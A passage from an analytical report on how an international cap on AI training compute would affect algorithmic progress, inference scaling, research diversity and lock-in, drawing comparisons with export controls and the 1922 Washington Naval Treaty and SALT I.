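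Much of what looks like a steady stream of better methods may therefore be two inventions that produced larger gains as developers applied them at larger scales. A cap would stop those gains from growing. Gundlach and colleagues say that limits on scaling, including legal ones, "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress. A cap could also make new methods harder to discover, since an idea that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small experiment.

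The usual model of AI progress is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A doubles, so does C, even with T fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this model with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while T is larger than A. In that case, if a cap kept T from growing, research on algorithms would stop increasing capability once A had caught up with T.

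The figures from Gundlach and colleagues also give a rough estimate of the savings in a world that has transformers but can't add compute. Excluding the gain from switching from LSTMs, the savings between 2017 and 2023 come to a factor of about 10 (3.7 × 2.6), or about 1.5 per year. To offset savings at that rate, a cap of 10^24 would only have to fall to 4.4 × 10^23 after two years.

That is probably too slow, because it leaves out most improvements in data and all of post-training. Epoch AI argues that better data accounts for most of the recent progress, and gives distillation as an example. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Models have also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress depends mainly on scale. Under a treaty, developers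 could still distill strong models that predate it, if the rules on counting a teacher's compute allowed this.

The extrapolation also stretches results from experiments whose largest transformers had 29 million parameters over five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI calls heroic. Even if it is correct, 1.3 × 10^22 is almost a hundred times below the strictest cap, so everything that transformers gain up to that scale would remain legal. A cap would also not reduce the value of the next big invention at 10^24. If someone found a design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, every developer could immediately use it at the full legal scale. Progress under a cap might then come in jumps separated by years of little change, so it would be dangerous to lower the cap on a fixed schedule and assume that this kept up with progress.

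So it is reasonable to worry about improvement by a factor of 16 a year in the first year or two, when developers could still copy and distil the models they already have, but that rate is a poor guide to the fifth year.

### More computation in use

Developers can also get more from a legal model after they have trained it. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He uses a rule of thumb from earlier research:

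effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

If a company trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then gives it 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) more inference than usual, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model might perform like one trained with almost 10^27 FLOP. On this rule, someone under the strictest proposed ban could reach the performance that the loosest one allows just by waiting longer for answers.

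Ord acknowledges the serious limitation that many techniques for using more inference stop helping at some point, and that getting past that point takes real research. But he notes that companies were making quick progress. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

If heavy inference uses a hundred times more compute per task, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. This would limit how much a dangerous model could do across the economy, but it would do less to stop someone with one important task. The MIRI post on catch-up mentions a study in which language models produced working cyber exploits for about $24 each, and concludes that inference costs are small compared with the budgets of many bad actors.

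A treaty could try to include inference in its limit. Ord objects that a model's legal status would then depend on how somebody used it. He suggests a possible fix, a lower threshold for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long inference. He doesn't seem very attached to this idea, since it would complicate the rule and make the threshold less clear.

### Ruiloba Portilla's test

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked Ord's arguments against public data in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He did the work as a fellow of MIRI's technical governance programme, but it does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. He matched test results and token counts from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main analysis uses four tests: graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), very hard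 expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam), and reasoning over long documents.

For each test he sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the models had used, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this for models with different amounts of training compute, from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, and for models from different half-years.

In every period studied, scores rise with more tokens, then flatten or fall. Models trained with more compute also score higher at any given number of tokens, so the best results need both.

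He estimates the exchange rate between training and inference compute from a single score, 0.70 on GPQA-Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached that score with 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP used 1.6 million. He reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude (1.4 would be a factor of 25). Both 1.16 and 1.4 fall within the range of 1 to 2 that he cites from earlier research.

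The stated rate is almost exactly Ord's. If one order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training, then one of training is worth 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 of inference. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla disagree about how far inference can substitute for training. Ord thinks clever engineering keeps raising the point where extra inference stops helping. Ruiloba Portilla thinks that if the diminishing returns persist, each amount of training compute has a ceiling, and extra inference can't make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^27. His data partly support Ord, because on some tests the number of tokens at which performance peaks has grown over time. He is also inconsistent about whether each extra token is becoming more useful. He finds no clear trend in his analysis, but he concludes that gains are getting steeper on some benchmarks.

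How much a model gains from additional tokens also depends on the task. He compares gpt-oss-20b with the larger gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times more compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times more from additional tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of using software tools in conversation, the smaller one gained more. Across the benchmarks, the larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder ones. This is mildly encouraging for a cap, since designing a weapon or automating AI research is presumably closer in difficulty to the harder benchmarks, but the evidence comes from one pair of models from one company.

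He acknowledges that the data are thin. Once he groups the results by training compute, tokens and release date, too few are left in each group to tell whether the exchange rate is changing. The training compute of most closed models is an estimate. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a token takes more compute in a large model than in a small one. He looks only at single runs of each test, so he can't say what happens when a developer generates thousands of answers and keeps the best.

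### Using inference to train a better model

Ord's other argument is about generating many answers and keeping the best. A developer can run a model for a long time on a problem, save its best work, and train a new model to produce work of that quality directly. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

This approach has already worked in the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with a network that looked at a position and guessed good moves. A search program called the network thousands of times to examine possible continuations, and played much better than the network could alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the search, gave the improved network back to the search program, and repeated the process. Ord recounts that after three days AlphaGo Zero beat the version that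 had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. After 40 days, even without any search, the network played at about the level of a human professional.

A game of Go has a clear winner, so the results always showed whether the program was improving. Mathematics and programming offer similar checks, but most other work does not. Ord says it is not at all clear that the method would succeed with language models, and lists several ways it could stall.

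A fixed cap would be poorly suited to stopping it. The two gaps in the MIRI draft matter most here. The draft probably doesn't count the compute used to generate training data, and it has no rule for adding up the compute used in successive rounds of post-training.

Ruiloba Portilla finds only indirect evidence on this argument but thinks it is harder to dismiss than the one about inference in use. Models have shrunk by about half every 15 months relative to the size that is most efficient to train, which makes each token cheaper to generate. He also calculates that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at a given level of performance falls by a median factor of 73 each year. If that is right, synthetic training data that costs $1 million to generate today would cost about $14,000 next year.

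The estimate of 73 times a year is unreliable. It rises to 32,000 when the trend lines are weighted by their statistical precision and falls to 27 when one outlying group is left out. The MIRI post cites another study that also accounts for the number of tokens and finds that prices for a given performance fall by only 5 to 10 times a year. These figures include cheaper hardware and, in some cases, price competition, so they overstate the improvement in methods. They all still suggest that synthetic data is getting cheaper. Outsiders cannot see whether any company is running the full loop.

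### Hooker's critique and the replies

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), written before most of this evidence existed, Sara Hooker argued that the thresholds in American and European rules were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She pointed out that small models often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and that better data, post-training and inference all improve a model without a larger first round of training.

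One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters that Meta's Llama 3 8B soon outperformed with 8 billion. Their developers reported about 3.5 trillion training tokens for Falcon and 15 trillion for Llama. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama. The gap is smaller in compute than in size, a factor of 5 instead of 22, because Meta trained its small model on more tokens. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would still have banned Falcon while allowing Llama, the better model.

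Defenders of thresholds had already conceded part of Hooker's criticism. Heim and Koessler recommended compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and Erben and colleagues give it a similar role. This is a good answer when a threshold only triggers further review. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork. The regulator can also use other tests to look for dangerous models below the threshold. A treaty cap bans training above the limit without a closer look, so Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to it than to the laws she was writing about.

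Ruiloba Portilla's results are a better defence of a cap. Models with more training compute score higher at any given number of tokens. This comparison pools models from different years, so newer methods may explain part of the gap. But gpt-oss-120b also beat the smaller gpt-oss-20b at every level of inference, and OpenAI released both on the same date. This suggests that a cap can make the best models in a given year less capable than they would otherwise be, even though it can't stop them from improving over time.

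Hooker's proposals included thresholds that adjust to the models of the day, combined with other measures of risk. This makes sense for a trigger, because the threshold rises as developers use more compute and so continues to cover the few most advanced models. A treaty meant to keep capability constant has to lower its limit as methods improve. Present estimates of how fast it would have to fall range from almost nothing to a factor of 60 a year.

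## What a limit does to the range of AI research

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of about 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and released by the end of 2028, with a 90% confidence interval of 103 to 306. About 30 such models existed in 2025, so a cap at 10^25 FLOP that took effect that year would have prevented about 135. This count is a poor measure of variety. If most of the 135 were language models with similar designs and training text, the cap would prevent a large gain in capability but have little effect on diversity.

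If a treaty only set a numerical limit on training compute, with no exemptions and no restrictions on research, there are reasonable arguments that it would narrow the range of AI development and others that it would widen it. Nearly all of these arguments are inferences about how developers would behave. Two studies have made relevant measurements, but both used data from a world without a cap.

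### Why a cap might narrow development

A limit on training compute would most clearly rule out methods that work only with a great deal of compute. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers had kept trying to build human knowledge into their systems by hand, but that breakthroughs had more often come from simple methods that could use more and more computation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites Sutton to explain why companies spend so heavily on compute, and adds that more compute also lets them test more ideas. If the pattern Sutton described continues, a cap excludes the kind of method with the best record and prevents researchers from learning which methods start to work just above the limit.

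A cap could also give every developer the same problem. Developers can now improve their models by adding chips, finding better data or changing the design. Under a cap, they would all have to get more out of a fixed amount of training. They might all choose the same solution, such as distilling the same few strong models from before the treaty, and end up with models that inherit the same faults. This is a guess, and there is a good argument against it. Efficiency can be improved in many ways, and a developer who can't outspend competitors has more reason to try an unusual one.

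The rule for counting compute would also influence research. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that all of them count training compute and none imposes a duty on inference. A treaty written the same way would favour methods that use more of their compute after training, such as long reasoning or generating many answers and choosing one. Those methods might spread because less of their compute counts toward the limit, whether or not they are the best use of the chips.

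Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warns that thresholds could encourage developers to game the number instead of reducing risk. Cohere trains language models, so it has an interest in the matter, and its argument is about incentives, with no measurements. If developers were gaming the EU's threshold, models should cluster just below 10^25 FLOP, but nobody seems to have published a study that looks for this.

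One developer's compute accounts show no sign of gaming the threshold. *Thomson* (2026), which describes further training of existing models for "sovereign AI" (AI that a country or organisation controls itself), uses the EU's hardware method to add up the compute for each stage. The larger model took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. A single example can't settle the question, and because the EU threshold only triggers extra duties, developers have less reason to stay below it than they would under a ban.

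### How much compute new methods have needed

A cap threatens new methods less if people can discover them with little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 improvements to pre-training. The improvements were used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and include those inherited from earlier versions. Barnett, who works at MIRI, chose these models because both companies had described their training in detail.

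For each improvement, he used the original paper to add up the compute for every model the researchers had trained, including comparison runs. He also recorded the speed of their hardware where he could. The table gives five of his examples, with the speeds converted to H100s at his rate of 1,000 trillion operations per second for each chip.

| Improvement | What it does | Compute for all experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
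|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of today's language models | 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads the memory needed for training over many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a costly step in the transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.5 |

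All the experiments in the transformer paper combined used 1/25,000 of the compute that the strictest proposed cap would allow for a single training run. The team ran them on one machine with eight graphics chips.

Barnett then worked out how many of the 36 improvements researchers could have developed under various caps. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have excluded about half, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

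His caps are stricter than those in the draft treaties, and they also work differently. Barnett imagines a budget for everything an organisation computes in a given period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month. The draft treaties limit each training run, so a developer could run as many smaller experiments as its chips allow. That freedom matters a lot in practice. In the three cases that Epoch AI examined, most of the spending on compute for research and development went to something other than the final training runs of released models. (Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the actual operations could be smaller.)

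A quarter of the improvements in Barnett's list took a negligible number of operations. They let a computer reach the same mathematical result faster, so nobody had to train a whole model to show that they worked. But testing them could take a lot of hardware at once, so a limit on hardware could stop this kind of research, while a limit on training compute would hardly affect it. ZeRO, for example, needed about 50 H100s' worth of chips, which is more than the MIRI draft allows outside a monitored facility. *A Narrow Path* would allow far more. Koopmanschap and Barten list its limit on processing speed as 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. At that speed, a cluster would need more than three years to reach the same plan's cap of 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit is the tighter of the two for a single cluster.

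Past experiments may be a poor guide to future ones because the compute they use is growing. Among the improvements that took a measurable amount of compute, the amount rose by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing power per dollar rose by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. If the trend continues, the median improvement in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP to develop, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow progress. That figure again covers all the experiments in a paper together, so if a team trains ten models of equal size, each takes a tenth of the total and stays below the strictest treaty cap.

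Barnett acknowledges gaps in the estimates. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and later teams often use much more compute to check that an idea still works at a larger scale. He also had no access to the methods of closed models and did not study post-training. On the other hand, the estimates may overstate how much compute was necessary, because researchers with less compute could have designed experiments that needed less.

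A more basic problem is that the study doesn't show that research under a cap would be varied, though it gives good reason to expect that research would continue. It counts improvements and gives each one the same weight, so a way of splitting text counts as much as the transformer. All 36 improvements also went into large language models of much the same kind. Barnett considers it plausible that scarce compute would lead researchers to different inventions, ones that are cheaper to develop and more useful for small systems, but nobody has tested this.

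A cap of 10^24 FLOP on single training runs would probably still allow first experiments on most new methods. It would prevent researchers from testing how those methods perform at larger scales, where some, like the transformer, gain most of their advantage. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would restrict both kinds of experiment only slightly for now.

### Why a cap might widen development

The case that a limit would widen AI research starts from how narrow the field already is. The leading companies compete by training larger versions of similar networks on similar chips. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) draws on economic theory to explain why competition tends to narrow research. A researcher who keeps working on an unfashionable method bears the full burden, while most of the benefit goes to other people, perhaps decades later. Companies racing each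 other for quick returns have even less reason to do this work. If a cap made further scaling illegal, some of the effort now spent on scaling would have to go elsewhere.

Variety is useful because it gives researchers other methods to switch to if a dominant one turns out to have a serious flaw. New methods also often combine old ones. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, for example, combined deep learning with a much older search technique.

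Klinger and colleagues tried to measure whether AI research was becoming narrower. They downloaded 1.84 million papers from a large online archive, picked out those about AI, and used an algorithm to sort the words in their abstracts into several hundred topics. They then measured diversity in three ways: by how evenly the papers were spread over the topics, by how different the topics were from each other, and by an index that combines the two:

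diversity = sum of (share of topic i × share of topic j × distance between i and j)

The sum includes every pair of different topics twice, once in each order. If a field's papers are split evenly between two topics with a distance of 1, the index is 0.5. If one topic's share grows to nine-tenths of the papers, the index falls to 0.18.

The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017, both by this index and by the measure of evenness. The measure of distance alone rose earlier and more smoothly before levelling off. Repeating the analysis with a different sorting algorithm and with other ways of selecting papers gave broadly similar results.

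Papers that involved companies were less diverse on every measure than papers that did not, in a comparison of thirty random samples of 1,000 papers from each group. Companies concentrated on topics such as computer vision, advertising and making software run faster on graphics chips, while universities did more work on health and ethics.

The result is weaker for individual organisations. Among 188 organisations, after accounting for how much each one published, 13 of the 18 estimates of the difference between companies and the rest are too imprecise to rule out no difference. The organisations with the narrowest research include MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft, so leading university groups seem to share the pattern, and blaming companies alone would be too simple.

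These measurements are evidence that variety stopped growing while there was no cap, but they end in August 2020, before chatbots changed the industry. Variety grew fastest between 2012 and 2017, when deep learning was taking off and developers were discovering what large amounts of compute could do. Since compute and variety increased together for several years, a cap on compute might not bring the variety back.

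### Who could train at the limit

A low cap would let many more groups train the largest legal models. Many universities, public laboratories and medium-sized companies can't come close to matching the leading companies today, but they could afford a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which MIRI prices at about a million dollars. A cap at 10^27 FLOP wouldn't help them, because a run of that size would cost a thousand times more.

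The million dollars covers only the final training run. If most compute spending goes on other work, as in the cases that Epoch AI examined, the compute budget for a new model would be more than twice that. More importantly, newcomers would be equal to established companies only in how much compute they could legally use to train a new model. Companies could keep using closed models they own from before the treaty, and a university's 10^24 FLOP model would have to compete with those.

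The limit on post-training may matter more than the main cap for developers who can't afford to train a model from scratch, because they often adapt someone else's open model. Both of the main models described in *Thomson* were made by further training, with 4.6 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. These amounts are well below the main cap of 10^24 FLOP, but the MIRI draft limits further training of pre-treaty models to 10^23 FLOP. Both projects would be illegal if the models they started from predated such a treaty. This would make it harder for a country or a small company to adapt an existing model to its own language or laws, which is one of the cheaper ways to add variety.

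A cap can help small developers and open up the field only if it stays above the compute that most researchers need. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for harmful uses of small AI models with the compute needed for ordinary academic and business projects, including work with text, audio and video. It concludes that thresholds low enough to block the harmful uses would significantly disrupt the ordinary projects.

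The effect on developers depends heavily on how high the cap is set. A cap around 10^24 FLOP would probably increase the number of groups working at the limit, provided the rules on post-training were looser than MIRI's. This is an inference from prices. Most of the new groups might build similar small language models, because there is a market for them.

### Specialised systems

Aguirre makes the most optimistic case for the effects of a cap. In "Engineering the future", the chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human* on what to build instead of AGI, he distinguishes between an AI system's autonomy, generality and capability. He argues that the danger lies in systems that combine all three. By "tool AI" he means systems that people can control, which in practice lack at least one of these properties or have it only to a limited degree. AlphaGo, for example, was extremely capable but could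 only play Go.

Aguirre expects that companies under a cap would spend their money on making smaller systems "better, more diverse, and more specialized". In his example, a developer with a fixed compute budget could use half to train a general model and the other half to make it very good at a narrow range of tasks.

He also hopes that under a compute limit, developers would build systems out of several parts, some of them ordinary software, so that people could follow what each part was doing. Such systems may take more engineering than training one enormous network, but the limit would make that work worthwhile by ruling out the easier option.

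Some evidence supports him. Companies already distil large models into smaller, more specialised ones because large models are expensive to run. Some of the most useful specialised systems also needed very little training compute. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. That is thousands of times below the strictest proposed cap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute. A single compute cap would therefore restrict large language models most and leave many other systems unaffected.

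But the trend towards distillation supports his argument less than it seems to. Companies distil their small specialised models from larger ones, and under a cap there would be no new larger ones to distil. The trend also started without a cap, so high running costs might produce much of the same variety anyway.

Some specialised systems are large. The biology model ESM3, which can generate new proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026). That is several thousand times more than AlphaFold used and about equal to the strictest proposed cap, which would therefore prevent a larger successor. The paper also argues that EU regulators could classify ESM3 as a general-purpose model with systemic risk even though it is below their compute threshold. If that is right, research that moves into biology wouldn't necessarily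 be safe.

The main difficulty with Aguirre's prediction is that his proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP is too high to affect most companies. A cap encourages companies to specialise only if they would otherwise have trained something larger, and very few can afford to exceed his. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks that models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth if developers kept refining them. This is a reasonable argument that a fixed size leaves plenty to explore. However, GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and the stricter drafts would forbid anyone to use that much for a new model. MIRI's cap would put the most pressure on developers to specialise, but it would also leave them the least compute for doing so.

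### Lock-in with a cap and without one

One could argue that a cap would free AI from a path it is stuck on, or get it stuck on a new one. The standard economic account of how technologies get stuck comes from Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. He studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. Chance events can give one technology an early lead, the lead makes it more attractive, and the economy can end up locked in to a technology that isn't the best one. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) found that this can happen even when everyone chooses rationally.

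Suppose researchers choose between methods A and B, one after another. Half of them value A at 10 points and B at 8, and the other half value them the other way round. Each researcher also gets 0.1 points for every earlier researcher who chose the same method, because those people have written software and trained students for it. If by luck A gets more than 20 people ahead, its lead is worth more than 2 points, so from then on even the researchers who prefer B choose A, however good B might have become.

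Suppose A's lead has grown to 100 and a government taxes A by 5 points. A researcher who prefers B still gets 8 − 5 + 10 = 13 points from A, counting only the bonus for A's lead, compared with 10 from B. This illustrates Arthur's finding that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily undo lock-in.

In AI, the increasing returns come largely from hardware. Sara Hooker wrote about this in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), four years before her critique of compute thresholds. She uses the title phrase for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had the main algorithm for training them by the 1960s and reinvented it twice, but ordinary processors were bad at the huge matrix multiplications involved. Researchers then found that graphics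 chips, made for video games, were good at them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Neural networks have since won, and chip companies design their products around them. Hooker's example of a possible loser is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. Building a chip to suit it would be a large gamble. In 2020, Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million and the time at two to three years. Her point is that nobody can easily find out whether capsule networks are the future, and she doesn't claim that they are.

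Without a cap, this lock-in probably gets stronger. Spending on each larger training run funds more of the same chips, software and engineers, and a rival method has to compete with an approach that keeps improving.

A cap would help unusual methods by removing one of the dominant method's advantages, its ability to improve through larger runs. A rival would only have to beat the best transformer that anyone can train with 10^24 FLOP, and it could attempt this for a few million dollars. But the dominant method would keep its engineers, its software and its chips, which companies would need for inference anyway. A capsule network, for example, would run no faster under a cap than it does now. Because a cap would hinder a method that already has an enormous lead, it would probably not be enough on its own to replace deep learning.

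A cap could also create its own lock-in, depending on how inspectors count compute. Suppose they estimate it from the hardware and assume that every developer uses 50% of the chips' peak speed. A new method that suits the chips badly might achieve only 5%. The inspectors would then count ten times as many operations as the method performed, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP would in effect be 10^23 for that method.

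*Thomson* shows the opposite error for a well-tuned method. Its total based on measured utilisation was about 2.2 times higher than a flat assumption of 30% would have given. A flat rate would therefore undercount established methods and overcount unfamiliar ones, adding a legal disadvantage to the one unfamiliar methods already face from the hardware. A treaty can largely avoid this by requiring measured utilisation or by counting the operations in the model itself.

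### Countries, and the evidence from export controls

Many countries could find the 120 or so H100s needed for a hundred-day run at 10^24 FLOP, but few have a company or public laboratory that could spare the 120,000 needed at 10^27. A low cap would thus bring other countries closer to the United States and China in new training. The two leading countries would still have most of the strong models trained before the treaty.

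The American restriction on exports of advanced AI chips to China is the closest thing to a real test of scarce compute. Chinese developers have continued to produce strong models under it, and some people conclude that scarcity makes researchers inventive. Barnett's list of 17 improvements for DeepSeek-V3 offers a little support, since DeepSeek had developed five of them itself. He cautions that companies tend to cite their own work, so the list probably overstates the Chinese contribution. It also can't show whether DeepSeek made those improvements because it was short of chips or would have made them anyway. Finding out would require comparing Chinese developers before and after the restrictions with similar developers elsewhere.

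Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states probably have enough hardware for the experiments. He infers this from the compute used to develop the 36 improvements and did not study Chinese laboratories directly.

Even a good study of Chinese developers would be a limited guide to a treaty's effects, because export controls restrict chips and a cap restricts training runs. A developer with fewer or slower chips can still train a large model by taking longer. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the strictest cap, in MIRI's draft, would allow, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took nearly eight times as much as that cap. Chinese developers under export controls have therefore had more freedom to scale than anyone would have under MIRI's draft.

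They could also learn from companies abroad that faced no such restriction. American developers kept training larger models, which showed what was possible and gave others something to imitate or distil. A worldwide cap would cut off these new examples for everyone.

Export controls may add variety in hardware that a cap would not. When Chinese companies can't buy the best American chips, they have a reason to buy Chinese ones, which gives designers of different hardware the customers that Hooker says they usually lack. Under a worldwide cap without export controls, those companies could buy from NVIDIA.

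## How earlier arms limits changed the weapons they covered

Arms treaties, like export controls, are an indirect guide to what a compute cap would do. Governments have put numerical limits on warships, missiles and nuclear tests since 1922, and historians have recorded much of what weapons designers did next. The table lists four of these limits.

| Treaty | What it counted | What it left uncounted | In force |
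|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Tons and gun size of each ship; total tons of capital ships and aircraft carriers | Number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | 1923–1936 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Launchers for long-range missiles, on land and on submarines | Warheads on each missile; mobile launchers; bombers | 1972, for five years |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Explosive yield of each underground test | Number of tests | From 1990 (signed 1974) |
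| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Interceptors, launchers and radars at permitted sites | Defences against shorter-range missiles | 1972–2002 |

### Warships, 1922

After the First World War, the main naval powers wanted to avoid a race to build battleships, mostly for financial reasons, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a history published by the US Navy. The *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy, and Japan* (1922) allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the signatories could not start building one before November 1931. The treaty separately allowed Britain and the United States 135,000 tons of aircraft carriers each,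 with a normal limit of 27,000 tons per ship.

Any other warship could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, and a navy could build as many as it liked. The treaty classed every warship over 10,000 tons, except carriers, as a capital ship. A cruiser of 10,001 tons would therefore have used up battleship allowance, and in most cases the navy could not have started building it for a decade. A cruiser of 10,000 tons faced neither restriction. Navies built cruisers up to the limit, and these became known as treaty cruisers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, names the *Pensacola* as the first American one.

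The parties also had to agree on how to weigh a ship. According to Naval Gazing, the obvious method was to include a fixed share of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions, but the Americans objected. The treaty instead counted the ship with its crew, weapons and stores but without fuel, so a navy could load more fuel for a longer voyage without using any of its allowance. A compute cap that leaves out the operations used to generate training data would have a similar gap.

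The most important change was in aircraft carriers. The treaty let each country convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, "in order to effect economy". The United States finished two battlecruisers as the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Somogyi and Blanton argue that because most navies had filled their battleship allowance but had hardly used their carrier allowance, the treaty did a lot to encourage carriers, which later dominated naval warfare. Carriers were not a new idea, since Britain had started building the *Hermes* in 1918, but the treaty made them cheaper while largely prohibiting the design that navies favoured.

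The same treaty therefore reduced the variety of naval designs in some ways and increased it in others. Cruisers in rival navies came to resemble each other, while a less established kind of ship got money and crews.

The limit on total tonnage probably also affected designs. An allowance of 135,000 tons is enough for five carriers of 27,000 tons or nine of 15,000, which was the size of the *Ranger*, the first American ship designed as a carrier from the start. In 1937 and 1938, after the limits had ended, Japan laid down two 25,000-ton carriers that Somogyi and Blanton praise for balancing aircraft capacity, speed and defensive armament. These ships would have met the old limit for a single carrier, so the compromises in earlier designs presumably came from the limit on total tonnage. The draft AI treaties limit each training run but set no national total, so they wouldn't force that trade-off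 between size and number.

The parties slowly closed some of the gaps. A conference met at Geneva in 1927 to deal with the growing numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy stayed away and the others could not agree. The London treaty of 1930, formally the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, then limited cruisers and destroyers. It also covered carriers of 10,000 tons or less, which the 1922 definition of a carrier had left out, and restricted their guns.

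The Washington treaty ended because Japan objected to its ratios between countries. Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but they refused. Hull (1934) confirmed in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* that the United States received Japan's notice on 29 December 1934. This was two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on 31 December 1936, the earliest date possible. Notice from one country ended the treaty for all five.

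Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses this treaty as a precedent for AI. He gives its minimum duration as about 14 years, which is close enough, but wrongly says Japan gave notice at the end of a "24-year period". Japan gave notice less than 13 years after signing, and the treaty was in force for a little over 13 years.

### Missile launchers, 1972

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both countries from starting to build new fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles. It also limited submarine missile launchers to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Launchers were practical to count because each side relied on its own satellites and other remote monitoring, and a satellite can photograph a silo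 but not the warheads inside a missile.

The agreement did not limit warheads. Since 1968, the United States had been testing missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) cites a White House letter from June 1972 that attributes about 5,900 warheads to 1,710 American missiles, or roughly three and a half each. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force.

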